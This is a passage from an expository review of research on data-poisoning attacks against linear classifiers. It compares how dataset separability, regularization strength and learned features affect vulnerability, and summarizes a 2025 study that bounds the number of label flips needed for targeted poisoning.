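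Two further experiments changed the data rather than the learner. On Enron, filtering outliers raised the ratio of separation to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11 and reduced the attack's effect from 31.9 to 25.6 points. The new ratio is close to the one for the digits 4 and 9, where the attack added only 6.6 points, so constraint size alone does not determine the damage. The filter left Enron's ratio of separation to spread at about 1.2.

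In the other experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from image networks. Features from deeper networks with more training separated the classes better and reduced the damage from poisoning. The correlation between each ratio and the rise in error was −0.98. The final classifier was always linear, so its vulnerability depended greatly on the features used to represent the images.

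### Whether the data replace regularization as a predictor

Suya and colleagues report that their results are insensitive to the regularization constant λ. This appears to conflict with the 2019 finding, but the two studies may cover different ranges of λ. Suya and colleagues used λ = 0.09 for every SVM in the table. Their objective adds λ times half the squared weights to the average loss, so λ corresponds to 1/(Cn). The 2019 linear SVMs were trained on 500 images with C = 0.01 and C = 100, which correspond to λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.00002. The value 0.09 is close to that of the strongly regularized 2019 SVM. If Suya and colleagues tried only values near 0.09, they could have missed the benefit of moving away from very weak regularization.

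The Enron result also shows that a fairly heavy penalty can give little protection on vulnerable data. At λ = 0.09, poisons equal to 3% of the clean emails added 32 points to the SVM's error. In the 2019 digit experiments, the weakly regularized SVM's average error rose by 26 points when poisons made up 20% of its training data. The attacks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but a model owner who knows only the penalty could badly misjudge the risk.

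The data measures also have weaknesses. They depend on the clean model's weight vector, whose direction can change with the penalty, so they are not independent of regularization. They also depend on which test points the researcher includes. The table leaves out points that the clean model misclassifies. Including them lowers Adult's ratio of separation to spread from 9.7 to 1.5, close to Enron's, although poisoning raises Adult's error by only three percentage points. Suya and colleagues explain that the measures on the full data track the final error better than they track the increase in error, and they describe their evidence across datasets as correlational, not causal. The correlation also rests on few independent cases, because there are only seven datasets and two of them are versions of Enron.

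### Counting the labels an attacker must change

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure a dataset's resistance independently of the training method. Their attacker can change training labels but not features, and wants one test point to receive a chosen label. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point the desired label. In one handwriting dataset with thousands of training examples, changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough for one test image of a 0.

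They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. They therefore calculate lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, they divide the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. This sum can't exceed the true number, because any classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each part. For the upper limit, they train a classifier that must give the test point the desired label, and count the training labels it contradicts. Across 15 datasets, the average robustness was as low as 3% in some cases.

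This attack has a different goal from availability poisoning. A classifier can get one chosen point wrong while its overall error hardly changes, so a low number of required label changes does not mean that a few poisons could greatly raise the overall error. The definition also does not depend on the loss or the penalty, so the number is the same for a linear SVM at any value of C. Training a regularized victim may not produce the classifier that fits every changed label, in which case the attacker needs more changes. The regularized victim may also misclassify the test point without any attack.

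Gupta and colleagues contrast their method with a label-changing attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2017. That attacker also doesn't know the victim, but must set a limit on the number of changes beforehand and supply an objective model of the desired result. Such attacks are relevant to transfer because they work without access to the victim. But they don't change the features, so the 2019 measure of gradient size, which describes the effect of moving a poison's features, does not apply to them directly.
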